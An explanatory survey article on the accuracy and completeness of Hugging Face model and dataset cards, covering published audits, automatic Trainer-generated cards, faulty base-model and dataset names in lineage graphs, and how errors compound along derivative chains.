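# How accurately public model cards report training data and methods

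## What a model card states and how a statement can be checked

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and describes what the model is, how its developers trained it and what people should use it for. Most readers find model cards on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download trained models and datasets. The largest hub is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models. On Hugging Face, the model card is the README file shown on a model's page. Datasets have a corresponding README, called the dataset card.

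People who choose a model rely on its card for facts they cannot easily learn by running the model, such as what data it was trained on and which existing model it was built from. The uploader supplies those facts, and *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) notes that Hugging Face does not check the content or structure of the README when someone publishes a model. Completeness, meaning whether the card fills in each field, is separate from accuracy, meaning whether the entries are true of the model, so a card with every field filled can still be wrong.

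### Models and their derivatives

A trained model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A configuration file (config.json) stored with the weights lists facts that software uses to build the model, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Many uploaders make a derivative of an existing model, called the base model, instead of training one from scratch.

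Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a narrower task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and then loads on top of an unchanged base model. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory. Merging combines the parameters of several models into one without additional training. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues) describes an open-source library that many people use for merging. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs.

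A model's lineage is the chain of base models behind it. Provenance is broader and also covers the data and people involved. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM language model, Granite 3.1, over five generations, relying on what uploaders had declared on the hub for each link. If an uploader near the start of a lineage names the wrong base model, the recorded lineages of all models derived from theirs are wrong too.

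### The proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. They suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

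Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned about unequal performance. Researchers had found commercial face-recognition systems that failed more often on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. The proposed model card therefore calls for detailed evaluation information, including error rates for each group and test datasets that third parties can obtain. It calls for much less about training data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this section "may not be possible to provide in practice", because the data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, they ask only for basic facts about how groups are distributed in the data.

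Mitchell and colleagues gave two sample cards, and readers can inspect the training data for only one of them. The card for a smile detector lists the training split of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs that anyone can download. The card for a classifier of toxic comments describes its data as proprietary, with comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and readers have to take that on trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended third-party audits alongside the cards.

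### How Hugging Face implements it

Hugging Face turned the proposal into a file with two parts. The lower part is free text. The upper part is a metadata header, a block of machine-readable fields. For an imaginary model called Heron-Mail, which a developer made by fine-tuning the equally imaginary Heron-7B-Instruct on 12,000 Spanish customer-service emails, a correct header could look like this:

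```
language: es
license: apache-2.0
base_model: heron-lab/Heron-7B-Instruct
datasets:
- maria-r/support-mail-es
```

The uploader can type all of these fields, along with tags, evaluation scores and the model's task. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, the site then displays the licence, links the base model, and lists the named datasets under "Datasets used to train:" if they are on the hub. Hugging Face's online course page *Building a model card* gives the example of the French model camembert-base, which the hub classifies as MIT-licensed and trained on the Oscar dataset because its header contains the entries "mit" and "oscar". The hub copies such labels from the README, although they look like something Hugging Face has established.

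For a card's free text, Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for one or two sentences on the training data, ideally with a link to a dataset card, and marks the training procedure and the base model as optional. It assigns the work to three roles, which one person may fill: a developer, a project organizer, and a "sociotechnic" who understands the model's effects on society. The writer may have had no part in the training. Bhat and colleagues found at least four cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of a model's creators.

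Software writes much of the rest. The Trainer, Hugging Face's standard tool for training models, can produce a card at the end of a run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) sampled fine-tuned language models at random and found that about half had a card in the Trainer's format. The tool copies the learning rate, batch size, random seed and other hyperparameters (training settings) from the run, so these entries are probably among the most reliable on the hub. The card's other entries are weaker. If the uploader gives no licence, the tool tries to copy the base model's. It prints "More information needed" under the headings for the model's description, intended uses and data, and includes a hidden comment with instructions for the uploader to proofread and complete the card.

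MergeKit's cards are more complete because a merge has a full written specification. The card *merge*, for instance, names the merging method and the four models that went into a small language model, and gives the numerical weight of each of the three models merged into the fourth. Uploaders can now also have an AI coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata, through an add-on that Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends.

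A third group of facts comes from the model's files. A weights file in the common safetensors format begins with an index that lists the type and shape of every block of numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the hub reads this index to display facts about a model without downloading the whole file. The page for weyl's *test_model* is marked "No model card" but still shows a size of 1.76 billion parameters and the number format F32. For models built with Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, the hub infers the task from the configuration file. It can recognize some other libraries by their file types, and it extracts paper identifiers from links in the card.

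It also infers whether a derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, although the base model's name still comes from the header. The list of relations does not include distillation, so a developer who trained a model on another model's outputs has no dedicated relation type for declaring this.

Hugging Face runs some checks on the header, and its Python library lets an uploader validate a card against the hub's rules. Those rules concern form, such as whether a licence identifier is valid. If Heron-Mail's header gave a valid identifier for the wrong licence, the card would pass.

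### Five ways a card can fail

Several cases fall between a missing fact and a false one, and auditors who lump them together get very different totals. An invented line about Heron-Mail can illustrate each case.

1. *No statement.* The whole card reads "license: apache-2.0". It has no field or heading for the data or the base model.
2. *An empty heading.* "Training Data: [More Information Needed]". The template supplied the heading and nobody wrote anything under it.
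3. *Text that does not fit its heading.* "Training Data: Heron-Mail answers most emails in under two seconds." This may well be true, but it is not about training data.
4. *An ambiguous reference.* "Fine-tuned from Heron on support-mail." The hub offers both Heron-7B and Heron-7B-Instruct, and several users have uploaded a dataset called support-mail.
5. *A false statement.* "Trained from scratch on 12,000 Spanish emails." The developer started from Heron-7B-Instruct.

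A script that counts filled fields will catch a missing statement, and will catch an empty heading if it excludes placeholder text. It will count a misplaced sentence, an ambiguous name or a false claim as documentation. A human reader can spot the misplaced sentence from the card alone and the ambiguous name by searching the hub for it, but can't tell from the card that the claim is false.

Real cards do not always fit one of these kinds. The automatic card *no_need_to_name_this* contains the sentence "This model was trained from scratch on an unknown dataset." The Trainer prints "trained from scratch" whenever it has no name for a base model, which can happen because the developer loaded the starting weights from a folder on their own computer. Missing information then appears on the card as a positive claim about the model, quite possibly a false one. Another automatic card, *test_trainer*,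 describes its model as a fine-tuned version of an empty link "on the None dataset", which makes it obvious that the information is missing.

A model card can also be too vague. Bhat and colleagues cite one that describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used text model). They accept that this description gives some idea of the intended input, but a user cannot tell from it whether the model suits news, social media or product reviews.

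### What a statement can be compared with

To test a card's accuracy, an auditor needs something other than the card. Which comparison is useful depends on the claim.

| Compared with | Can settle | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Architecture, number of layers, vocabulary size | The training data |
| Weights | Parameter count, number format, often kinship with a stated base model | Most facts about data and method |
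| Training code | Hyperparameters, preprocessing, the dataset that the script loads | Whether this script produced these weights |
| Paper | What the developers reported about data and method | Whether the upload is the model in the paper |
| The dataset itself | Its size, language, labels and licence terms | Whether the developer trained the model on it |
| Independent tests | Scores and abilities, sometimes traces of particular data | Most details of the training procedure |

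The configuration file and the weights are the strongest evidence here, since the model cannot run without them. If an uploader enters the wrong vocabulary size in config.json, the model usually won't load, but the same mistake in the README has no effect on the model. An auditor could refute the statement that Heron-Mail was "trained from scratch" by showing that its weights differ only slightly from those of Heron-7B-Instruct.

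Code and papers are weaker evidence, because they often come from the same people as the card. If all three agree, that is some evidence of accuracy but not proof. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the auditor still has to find out which. Papers also sometimes take the place of cards. Of the 132 pieces of documentation that Bhat and colleagues examined, on Hugging Face and elsewhere, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarizing its key information.

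An auditor can test a stated method by repeating the training, but the result can depend on the random seed. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, to detect made-up answers, and repeated the training many times, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level and several did no better than chance. One bad result from rerunning a published setup therefore doesn't show that the card is false. A card can also truthfully report a score that a new run is unlikely to match, if the developer kept the best of several attempts.

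Hugging Face has begun to verify some test scores itself. According to its *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge only if the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service. Other scores may carry a link to a source, or a mark showing that someone in the community submitted them. The badge does not cover claims about the training data or the base model.

### Why most auditors count filled fields

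Most published audits of model cards measure completeness. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counts which fields could be filled for about 98,000 models. (An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and licences in an AI system.) *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) grades 100 cards on three levels of completeness. The obvious reason for measuring completeness is that a program can read a README in a fraction of a second, while checking one sentence about training data may take a person hours and still give no answer.

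Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each card described its model, but their raters could not agree. They switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a card covers a topic at all, accepting that the answers would not show whether the information was correct. In the second round of rating, the raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed most on the questions about the model's intended inputs and the description of its training data. After the team clarified those questions, agreement on them rose to 0.73. Since careful readers can disagree about whether a card describes its data, the percentage from any single completeness audit should be treated as approximate.

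Researchers can measure a card's accuracy when they have a reliable source to compare it with. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports such a test on cards that a program wrote from the files in a model's repository. A jury of language models judged, section by section, whether the files supported the text. The researchers first gave the jurors every file, and later only the files that the generated card cited. The smaller set makes the task manageable, but a juror given only those files cannot detect a contradiction in another file. The method also requires files that contain the answer, and repositories often have none for training data.

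An auditor can check only what a model card states. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, reports that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models had a datasets tag. An auditor who starts from that tag can test only the uploaders who declared their data, and they may well be more careful than the rest.

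## Surveys of missing fields and template text

Researchers have surveyed Hugging Face model cards since 2022, some by reading a few hundred and some by running scripts over the whole hub. They report that between 7% and 79% of models disclose training data. Much of that range reflects differences in which models they counted and what they accepted as disclosure, though disclosure also seems to have become less common.

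### Model cards in 2022 and 2023

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) collected every model card on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. The hub then held 55,280 models, and 60.38% of them had no card or an empty one. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 378 of the remaining cards and compared the text of each section with its heading.

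Of these cards, 93.7% had a model details section, but in 21.6% the content did not fit the heading. A Training Data section appeared in 57.7% and was empty in 30.2%. Both training-data figures appear to be shares of all 378 cards. If so, more than half of the Training Data sections were empty.

Three months later, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used a script to survey the whole hub. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had cards, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The script detected sections by keyword, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. It found a Training section in 74.3% of cards, a Limitations section in 17.4% and an Evaluation section in 15.4%.

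Although 74.3% of cards have a Training section, most of these sections don't describe the training data. Liang and colleagues sorted their sentences by topic and found training data in only 32.7% of the sections and hyperparameters in 39.5%. About 24% of cards (74.3% × 32.7%) therefore describe their data in that section. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues checked cards by hand and found a similar share, with at most 27.5% having any text under Training Data.

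Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, used a script to check 159,132 models for a datasets tag in February 2023 and found one on about 14%. Many uploaders describe their data in prose instead, so the researchers also read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models, with two people judging each card independently.

Of those 389 cards, 226 (58%) described the training data in some way, and only 143 of the 226 had the tag. Some descriptions were of little practical use. The card for gpt2-medium, for example, names WebText, a 40-gigabyte text collection that is not public. None of the 62 reinforcement-learning models in the sample declared a dataset, but such models learn by acting in a simulated environment and may have no dataset to declare. Without them, the share of cards that described training data rises to 69%.

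### Dataset cards

A model card that names a dataset often leaves the details to the dataset's own card, but the early surveys found those details missing even more often from dataset cards than from model cards. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found no card, or an empty one, for 71.52% of 6,758 datasets. Of the 321 dataset cards they read, only 18% had text on where the source data came from, and 12% identified the annotators.

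*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reports that 14,011 of 24,065 datasets (58.2%) had a README in March 2023. But 6,578 of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any text. Counting the files without checking their contents would have given almost twice the true rate.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether each card had content in all five sections that the Hugging Face community recommends: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. Of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86.0% had content in all five, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

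The test looked for the recommended headings word for word, so a card with the same facts under different headings would fail. A card could also pass with very little text. In the top 100 cards, the section for biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the words. Five doctoral students rated 150 cards, drawn from the whole set, on a scale from 0 to 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for how well they described the dataset and 1.21 for its preprocessing.

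### Counts from 2025 and 2026

A larger share of models now have cards. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of their 1.86 million models, compared with roughly 40% in the 2022 surveys. The median card had 238 words. Derivative models tended to have shorter cards with more template text than their base models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026, but describes the cards' quality as highly uneven.

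The share of models with declared training data, by contrast, fell. It was about 14% in Pepe and colleagues' count and 9.9% in a map of 760,460 models by Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* counted 136,890 tagged models among 1,922,385 in August 2025, or 7.1%.

Developers continued to declare data, but the number of tagged models grew sixfold between February 2023 and August 2025, while the hub grew twelvefold. Ignoring deletions, about 6.5% of the models added in that period had the tag. Many of the new models are probably experiments and class exercises that nobody else will use, since only 7.7% of all models had received at least one "like".

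Declarations of a base model became more common over roughly the same period, rising from 15.4% in Stalnaker and colleagues' map to 29.6% in August 2025. One likely reason is that software can often fill in this field. A training tool can usually read the base model's name from the files it loads but may have no name for a developer's private data. The 7.1% is a completeness rate but the 29.6% is not, because nearly every model has training data, whereas a model trained from scratch has no base model to declare.

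*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, reports a steeper fall from a much higher starting point. The share of models with some disclosed information about their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Annotators were told to check the associated paper as well as the card, and could label general descriptions such as "web data", so they were looking for much more than a tag.

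### Why the percentages differ

Pepe and colleagues' figures come from one hub in one month, so they show separately how the disclosure rate depends on which models are counted and on what counts as disclosure. Across all models, 14% had a datasets tag. Among the popular models in the sample, 37% had one (143 of 389), and the share rose to 58% when the readers also accepted disclosure in prose.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) filtered 2,942,466 models by popularity and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about one in thirty. Their software, which generates an AI bill of materials for each model, found a dataset for 39.35% of those.

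| Source | Models counted | What counted as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues | All 159,132 | Datasets tag | 14% |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389 heavily downloaded | Any description in the card | 58% |
| Stalnaker and colleagues | 760,460 | Dataset named in the metadata | 9.9% |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | All 1,922,385 | Datasets tag | 7.1% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Dataset field in a generated inventory | 39% |
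| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models from 2025 | Any information in the card or paper | 39% |

The matching 39% figures in the last two rows are a coincidence. Erfan and colleagues' software could only use what it extracted from a repository, while the annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* could read a paper.

The counts also depend on how a survey treats derivatives. Those annotators judged a derivative only on the data that its developer had added. A fine-tuned BERT model whose developer named no new data counted as "not disclosed", even though BERT's own training data is public. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* instead traces supply chains and credits a model with any dataset that one of its ancestors declared. Of the 152,246 models that had at least one like or were ancestors of such a model, it could link 39,942 (about 26%) to a dataset. The choice between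 these rules will matter more as derivatives make up more of the hub.

Two similar percentages can also have different denominators. Liang and colleagues' 15.4% for evaluation is a share of cards, or 6.6% of all models. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), report 15.9% for evaluation as a share of the 456,545 models they judged ready for use in June 2024. The two figures cannot be compared, so their similarity does not show that reporting stayed the same.

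Uploaders choose their own headings, which is a further problem for scripts that search for them. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading commercial models. These included 97 names for usage sections, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. The *Atlas* also reports that over 90% of the Hugging Face cards include evaluation metrics, about six times the rate that Liang and colleagues found by searching for keywords. The selection of cards may explain part of this gap, but the *Atlas* also counted metrics as present when a card mentioned them only superficially.

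### Effects on downloads and questions

Popular models tend to have fuller cards, and Liang and colleagues tested whether the card helps make the model popular. They picked 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes on each, and the team uploaded the cards in two batches in consecutive weeks of November 2022. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

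Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were tracked over the holiday too.

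So the evidence that a good card attracts users comes from 16 models. Cards and popularity could equally be linked because developers take more trouble over the card when many people already use the model.

Missing information in model cards leaves users with questions. For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (2025), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 model-page discussions in which someone had asked a question. About 31% had received no reply. They estimated that a card following a standard template could have answered 42.5% of the questions they analysed. Many of the others were about how to run the model and what hardware it needs, which the template does not cover.

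### A card from the Trainer, line by line

Automatic cards have a large influence on all these counts. Suppose that the developer of Heron-Mail, the imaginary model for customer emails, had saved the base model in a folder on their own computer and loaded the emails from a spreadsheet file. If they trained with Hugging Face's Trainer and never edited the card, it would read roughly as follows, with some lines left out:

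```
heron-mail
This model was trained from scratch on an unknown dataset.
It achieves the following results on the evaluation set:
  Loss: 0.8127

[three headings, for the description, uses and data,
 each followed only by "More information needed"]

Training hyperparameters
  learning_rate: 2e-05
  train_batch_size: 8
  seed: 42
  num_epochs: 3

Framework versions
  Transformers 4.57.1
  Pytorch 2.8.0
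```

The Trainer builds the first sentence from the names of the base model and the dataset. It falsely writes "trained from scratch" because the base model came from a local folder. It also writes "an unknown dataset" because the spreadsheet file has no hub name, even though the developer knows what the dataset is.

The Trainer computed the loss, a measure of the model's error, during the run. The loss is almost certainly correct, but readers can do little with it because the card does not identify the evaluation set.

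The Trainer cannot determine what the model is for or where the emails came from, so it prints "More information needed" under those three headings.

The hyperparameters come from the training run and the framework versions from the installed libraries, so these entries would be wrong only if the developer later changed the weights, for example by training further with another tool, and kept the old card.

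The survey results show traces of this template. The sections Lang Oreamuno and colleagues most often found empty were Intended Use, Training Data and Evaluation Data, and the Trainer prints a placeholder for each of these subjects. The rates for Intended Use and Training Data were also nearly the same, at 31% and 30.2%, as one would expect if the same unedited cards accounted for most of both. Automatically generated cards may also help explain why Liang and colleagues found hyperparameters more often than data in Training sections, and why Training sections were becoming more common while most other sections became rarer.

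The effect is clearest in sections on environmental impact. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had one, and in 542 of those the text matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. People apparently wrote the other 97 themselves.

### Filled fields that may be false

Widely used models can have unfinished cards too. OpenAI's clip-vit-large-patch14-336 is a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It had 5,827,027 downloads when Stalnaker and colleagues examined it, and its card contained little except basic hyperparameters and framework versions. Software can fill in both automatically, so this was probably a generated card that nobody had completed. A survey that records only whether a model has a card would count this model as documented.

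Microsoft's TrOCR, which reads text in images, has a much fuller card. According to a notice on the card, Hugging Face staff wrote it because the model's developers had not provided one. The staff could draw on a research paper and public code, but they were describing training that other people had done, so any error in the paper or in their reading of it would pass into the card.

A completeness survey would rightly rate the TrOCR card above the CLIP card, because readers learn more from it. But none of these surveys tested whether the cards' text was true. Even the human readers would have taken "trained from scratch" on the Heron-Mail card for information about training.

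The datasets tag has the same weakness. According to Laufer and colleagues, the dataset that appears most often in Hugging Face's model metadata is "imagefolder", which is the name of a loader in Hugging Face's software that reads pictures from a folder, not a dataset. When a developer trains on their own pictures, the Trainer can copy the loader's name into the card as the dataset's name. A script that counts datasets tags will then record the training data as declared for each of these models.

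## Dataset and base-model names in a map of 760,460 models

A name in a card's header helps trace provenance only if it leads to the right dataset or model. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (2025), Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues tried to follow these names across Hugging Face and recorded the problems they encountered.

In July 2024 the researchers downloaded the metadata of 760,460 models and a list of 175,000 datasets. For each model they collected the base models and datasets that the uploader had declared in the header or tags. Hugging Face's API did not return the metadata of 7,258 models, nearly always because visitors had to accept terms of use, so the researchers extracted it from the web pages. They matched each name to the hub's internal identifier. For instance, "xlm-roberta-base" is short for FacebookAI/xlm-roberta-base,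 whose identifier is a string of 24 letters and digits.

The researchers built a graph from the matched names. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from model B to model A if A's uploader listed B as a base model. A correct header for the imaginary Heron-Mail would produce one arrow, from Heron-7B-Instruct to Heron-Mail. The graph has 761,826 models and 126,320 arrows. It contains more models than they downloaded because some uploaders named base models that were not on the hub.

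Of the models, 83.5% have no arrow. A missing arrow is poor evidence that a model was trained from scratch, though some of these models were. The researchers examined 187 of the most popular models by hand and found eight quantized versions of other models, none of which had a base model listed in the proper field.

The researchers met several kinds of fault among the names that uploaders did declare:

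| Fault | Count | Example or likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name had changed | 596 models | 222gate/Blurdus-7b-v0.1 became gate369/Blurdus-7b-v0.1 |
| Base model given without its owner | 16,477 references | "roberta-base" |
| Dataset not found on the hub | 34,159 references | Deleted or private datasets, typing errors, usernames |
| Base model not found on the hub | 2,501 references | Deleted, private or renamed models |
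| Model listed as its own base | 675 models | Probably typing errors in most cases |
| Model listed as a dataset | 1,416 references | A mistake, or training on that model's outputs |
| Same base model listed more than once | 310 models | One header repeated the same name 64 times |

### Names that change or fit several models

Stalnaker and colleagues found no uploader who referred to a base model or dataset by its internal identifier. Uploaders write a readable name, usually in the form "owner/model", and either half can change. For example, a user who had published three datasets as "ehartford" later renamed the account "cognitivecomputations", so names that were correct when other people wrote their cards went out of date.

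Hugging Face often redirects an old name to the new one, and the researchers used these redirects to repair references to old names. They could not determine how long Hugging Face keeps a redirect, or what happens if someone else takes the old name.

Short names, which leave out the model's owner, are a bigger problem. They account for 16,477 references, or roughly 13% of all the arrows in the map. "roberta-base" almost certainly means Facebook's well-known model, but 39 other models on the hub had the same name. Other names can't be matched to a particular model without the owner. For example, 5,660 models were called ppo-LunarLander-v2, and 1,727 were called my_awesome_model, the example name in a Hugging Face tutorial.

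Where several models shared a name, the researchers assumed that the uploader meant the most popular one. That is a sensible guess, but its errors all favor popular models. If a developer fine-tuned an obscure copy of a famous model and left out the owner's name, the graph lists the famous model as the parent. Popular models may therefore have somewhat fewer direct descendants than the graph shows.

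A recognizable dataset name can still be ambiguous. The model cards for some of the most popular models list "wikihow" as training data. This could mean the dataset wangwilliamyang/wikihow, another collection of wikiHow articles, or text that the developers took from the website themselves. These could differ in size, date and cleaning, so a user cannot tell from the name whether a particular article was in the training data.

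### Names that lead nowhere

The 34,159 dataset references that the researchers could not match contain only 4,755 different names, so each name appears about seven times on average. Typing errors would rarely repeat this often, so much of the total seems more likely to come from software defaults and widely used private or external datasets. The loader name "imagefolder" is probably among them.

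Popular models have this problem too. The researchers examined 187 of them by hand and found 107 declared dataset names, 11 of which led to an error page.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a later study of newer data, had a similar difficulty. It collected 12,514 different dataset names from the models whose supply chains it traced. Many names lacked the owner, so the researchers searched Hugging Face for the full form and could resolve 10,193 of the names, or 81%. A successful search shows only that a dataset with a suitable name exists, not that the model was trained on it. The 2,321 unresolved names may still be accurate, since a developer may well have trained on a dataset that is private or hosted elsewhere.

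### Names that cannot be right

A few declarations are impossible as written. Stalnaker and colleagues found 684 loops in the graph, where following the arrows from a model leads back to the same model. In 675 of them, the model was listed as its own base. The researchers suggest most are typing errors, although some may be traces of repeated fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model further and uploads the result under the old name.

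Most of these loops are harmless, but 154 of the self-referring models were also the declared base of another model. Tracing the lineage of that other model leads to a model that names itself as its own base.

The 1,416 models listed as datasets are harder to interpret. The header has no field for distillation, so an uploader might reasonably list the model that produced the training text under "datasets". An uploader might also list a model there by mistake, and the metadata doesn't show which happened.

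Hugging Face could catch many of these faults when someone uploads a card. Stalnaker and colleagues recommend that the site check for repeated names and self-references, match each name to its internal identifier and store the two together. They explain that the faults persist without such checks because a misspelled base model in a README doesn't cause anything to fail. In ordinary software, the computer installs packages from the list of dependencies, so if a developer misspells the name of a required package, the installation fails and someone fixes it.

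The counts cover only names that were malformed, ambiguous or impossible to match. If the header of Heron-Mail gave Heron-7B as the base model instead of Heron-7B-Instruct, the graph would link Heron-Mail to the wrong model and the counts would miss the error. Stalnaker and colleagues did not test for such errors, so their figures cannot show how often declarations are false.

### Misleading names for the models themselves

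People also infer a model's origin and design from its own name. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, studied how uploaders choose these names and how users check them. They used a language model to split the names of 14,296 models, each with more than 50 downloads, into parts. About 85% of the names included the architecture (the network's design), such as "bert" in bert-base-uncased.

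Jiang and colleagues define a naming inconsistency as a model name or architecture label that does not correctly reflect the model's design or purpose. Nvidia's speech-recognition model Parakeet, which had about 15,000 downloads a month, had the wrong one of two similar architecture labels, and users spent considerable effort working out why it would not load properly. The text model Longformer at first had the label of another model, BART, until Hugging Face corrected it. Meta's translation model NLLB is a milder case, and people may disagree about whether its name is misleading. Meta chose a new name because the model had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, but the architecture label is that of an older model, M2M.

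Users noticed the false label in the first two cases because it affected how the software loaded the model. A false base model in the header does not affect loading, so it will probably go uncorrected for longer.

Jiang and colleagues also surveyed 108 Hugging Face users, of whom 52 described how they check whether a model's name is right. The most common method, reported by 36 users, was to read the model card or other metadata supplied with the model, which the uploader also wrote. Twenty-four inspected the model itself, such as by running it or looking at its layers, and 11 consulted outside sources such as papers and forums. Some users gave more than one answer.

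The researchers built a tool called DARA to automate the inspection. It loads a model, lists its layers and the connections between them, and predicts the labels the model should have. A mismatch between the prediction and the uploader's label suggests that the label may be wrong. DARA's reported accuracy was between 94% and 99% for the broad model type, but only 72% for the exact architecture label and 76% for the task.

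These percentages measure agreement with uploaders' labels, not how many of those labels are true, because DARA was trained on the same kind of labels. DARA also cannot settle questions of lineage. For example, Heron-7B and Heron-7B-Instruct would have identical layers, so DARA could not identify which one a developer started from.

### When the card and the configuration file agree

The best evidence that declared base models are accurate comes from Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. They collected the configuration files of 317,133 language models and looked for the name of each model's parent in the `_name_or_path` configuration field and the `base_model` field in the card's header. Where both fields named a parent, they found no discrepancies.

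They report this in a single sentence about their method, with one example and no count of the models compared. The finding is still informative because, if uploaders often typed the wrong base model into the header, some of those entries should have conflicted with the configuration file.

The comparison can only cover models with a usable name in both places, and the configuration field often has none. When a developer loads the starting weights from a folder, the software records the folder's path instead of a model name. The configuration file of PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, for example, gives the model's origin as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", a temporary directory. Ajibode and colleagues found some entry for 93% of the models. After they discarded folders and names that did not lead to a public model in their collection, 150,951 parent–child pairs remained, so they could trace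 a parent for at most 48% of the models.

The more serious problem is that the two fields often have the same source. Hugging Face's Trainer can fill in both from the name under which it loaded the starting weights. Suppose someone uploads a copy of Heron-7B-Instruct under the name pedro/Heron-7B, and the developer of Heron-Mail downloads this copy and trains it further. The software then writes "pedro/Heron-7B" in both the configuration file and the card. Because the fields match, a reader will reasonably but wrongly conclude that Heron-Mail comes from the plain Heron-7B. Only a comparison of the weights would be likely to reveal the mistake.

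Two matching entries are stronger evidence if people filled them in independently than if software copied one from the other. Suppose each field is right 90% of the time, and two wrong entries give the same wrong name one time in ten. If two people filled in the fields independently, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. The names would then match in 81.1% of cases, and a matching name would be right about 99.9% of the time (0.81 / 0.811). If software copied one field from the other, the names would always match, but they would be right only 90% of the time, the same as a single field.

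Most real cases presumably lie between these extremes. A person who edits the header by hand after training partly checks the software. Nobody knows how many of the study's matching pairs came from such edits.

### Errors along a chain

Someone who wants a model's full lineage needs every link in it to be right. Consider a chain of five models: Heron-7B, Heron-7B-Instruct, Heron-Mail, a quantized version of Heron-Mail, and a fine-tune of that version. It has four links, each resting on one uploader's declaration. If each declaration is right with probability 0.9, and errors occur independently, the probability that the whole chain is right is

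0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%.

This depth is realistic, since the Granite 3.1 family that Laufer and colleagues traced has five generations. Stalnaker and colleagues extracted 53,151 chains from their graph, each running from a model with no declared base to one with no declared derivatives. The median chain had four models and three links, which would give a 73% chance of a flawless record on the same assumptions. The longest had 40 models and 39 links, which would give a chance of under 2%.

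The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, since no study has measured how often a declared base model is right. The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the share of four-link chains that are entirely right could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the four links in a chain are always right or wrong together, and 60% if no chain has more than one wrong link.

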